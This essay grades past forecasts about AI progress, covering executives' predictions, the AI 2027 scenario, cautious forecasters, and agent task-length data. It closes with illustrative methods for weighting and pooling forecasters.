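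The mathematics forecast may turn out to be much further off. In December 2024 the researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but nobody has formally validated it and Todd thinks validation could take several years. In October the company published hundreds of other results. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that those without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. If the Navier–Stokes proof fails, one of the checked results might still fulfil the forecast, depending on how famous the problem has to be.

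Todd missed this one too, giving it a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Executives

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps a public list of predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses were by Amodei, Musk and Altman. But the site chooses bold claims, and it marks them as hits or misses without recording how late a miss was. Whether a prediction counts as a miss also depends on its original wording.

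In March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* generously took him to mean only code at Anthropic, and still doubted that the prediction had come true seven months later. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, so 14 months after the prediction the company still hadn't reported reaching 90%.

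Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post written a year after the prediction, is more generous to Amodei. It guesses that AI may well have generated 90% of all the lines of code written that day. This could be true even if AI's share of merged code at Anthropic was lower, because people throw away much of the code that AI generates. Amodei's phrase "the code" could mean either all the code generated or only the code merged.

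**Musk on intelligence.** The site records Musk's prediction as AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and his forecast to Tangen extended to the spring of 2026. Both deadlines have passed, and AI systems still need people's help with a day of research, so they aren't smarter than the smartest human in general. Even if he meant a particular kind of intelligence, such as mathematics, OpenAI's claimed proof came after both deadlines.

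In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Because of the "may", the sentence can't strictly be false, but most readers will have taken it as a forecast. Jensen Huang had also called 2025 "the year of AI agents". Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Karpathy still thought agents were far from reliable. Agents did change how OpenAI works, but the large rise in their use there came in the summer of 2026, about six months after Altman's deadline.

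The predictions about code and agents are fairly consistent with Todd's rule, and Musk's is a worse miss. All three were too early.

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 is the next to come due. Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Redwood Research knows of no other AI company with an official AGI date.

### The AI 2027 scenario

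The *AI 2027* scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is easier to grade than most forecasts because it describes events month by month. The team has graded it twice. They also later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long late tail.

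*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the AI Futures Project's first review, gave an adjusted estimate in which a rapid takeoff starts in mid-2028 and reaches superintelligence in mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario placed at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would happen 37 to 47 months after publication, between spring 2028 and early 2029.

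The average hides large errors in both directions. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says the scenario also had AI by now completing software tasks that take people months. As of May, the longest task length METR had measured at 80% success was about three hours. The scenario therefore looks too slow if revenue gets more weight and far too fast if task length does.

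Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Like the executives' forecasts, it has been a little early overall, though its authors had no AI product to sell.

### Where the cautious side was right

In 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July is about a third of 1% of the American economy, so their revenue could beat every forecast without showing up clearly in national figures.

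Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people confuse predicting that AI will get much better very fast with predicting that it will transform the world. He thinks the first prediction has clearly been right, which makes the lack of disruption "even more puzzling". This is an opinion piece, but the scored forecasts mostly fit his distinction. Altman has admitted overestimating the disruption. In May 2026, he told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

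The oldest of the settled misses came from the same mistake, made by Geoffrey Hinton rather than an AI company's chief executive. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than they were within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. This doesn't strictly refute his claim about performance, but it does show that his advice was bad.

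Hinton now calls the prediction "way early", according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He said cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and had chosen a post where he only interpreted scans. Forecasters who predict the end of an occupation from one of its tasks could easily make the same mistake.

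The performance of AI agents is the cautious side's best evidence about AI's ability itself. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, Naam found that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates for current models based on METR's test tasks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

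Part of this gap comes from whose time each measure uses. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts are ten times faster, a gap of about three to four times remains, which two more doublings would close. The growth rate of the real-world figure therefore matters more than the size of the gap. Naam argues that from June to October this figure grew far more slowly at OpenAI than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. If he is right, the benchmarks that panels underestimated are a poor guide to progress on real work. But four months is a short period, and staff may give models harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

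### Combining the two sides

If each side has been wrong in its own direction, the obvious response is to average them. Suppose an executive gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030, as Hassabis did, and a panel gives the same event 10%, an illustrative figure. The pooled chance depends on the weights:

| Weights (executive : panel) | Calculation | Pooled chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | (50 + 10) / 2 | 30% |
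| 1:3 | (50 + 3 × 10) / 4 | 20% |

Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 1 for the executive and 1 to 9 for the panel. Equal weights give odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, and giving the panel three times the executive's weight gives about 16%. The method therefore matters less here than the weights.

It would be convenient to take the weights from track records. One way is to start both sides at the same weight and multiply each side's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened. With invented forecasts for two questions that have since been settled, this gives:

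| Question | Executive | Panel | Result | Weights | Pooled chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI pass a hard mathematics test this year? | 80% | 20% | Yes | 4:1 | 42% |
| Will AI visibly cut office employment this year? | 60% | 10% | No | 1:2.25 | 22% |

Using both questions gives weights of about 1.8:1 and a pooled chance of 36%. The answer therefore ranges from 22% to 42%, depending on which questions are counted. The mathematics question may be more relevant to AI that can do most work, while the employment question is probably more relevant to AI that transforms the economy. Nobody can yet check which questions predict AGI, because it hasn't arrived.

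Counting more questions doesn't necessarily help. With three mathematics tests and the same forecasts for each, the executive's weight rises to 64:1 and the pooled chance to 49%, even if all three tests reflect the same burst of progress. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to start AI companies, so executives would look skilful when progress is fast and foolish when it is slow, whether or not they had special knowledge.

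Weights also can't correct a forecaster who is usually wrong in the same direction. If company leaders' dates tend to be too early, it makes more sense to move them later than to give them less weight. Hassabis's 50% date, the end of 2030, was about six years away when he gave it in January 2025. Todd's rule would stretch that to between six and 18 years. Eighteen years would run to the end of 2042, the researchers' date for machines that can do every task. But the rule comes from predictions about the next few months and may not apply to one about the next six years.
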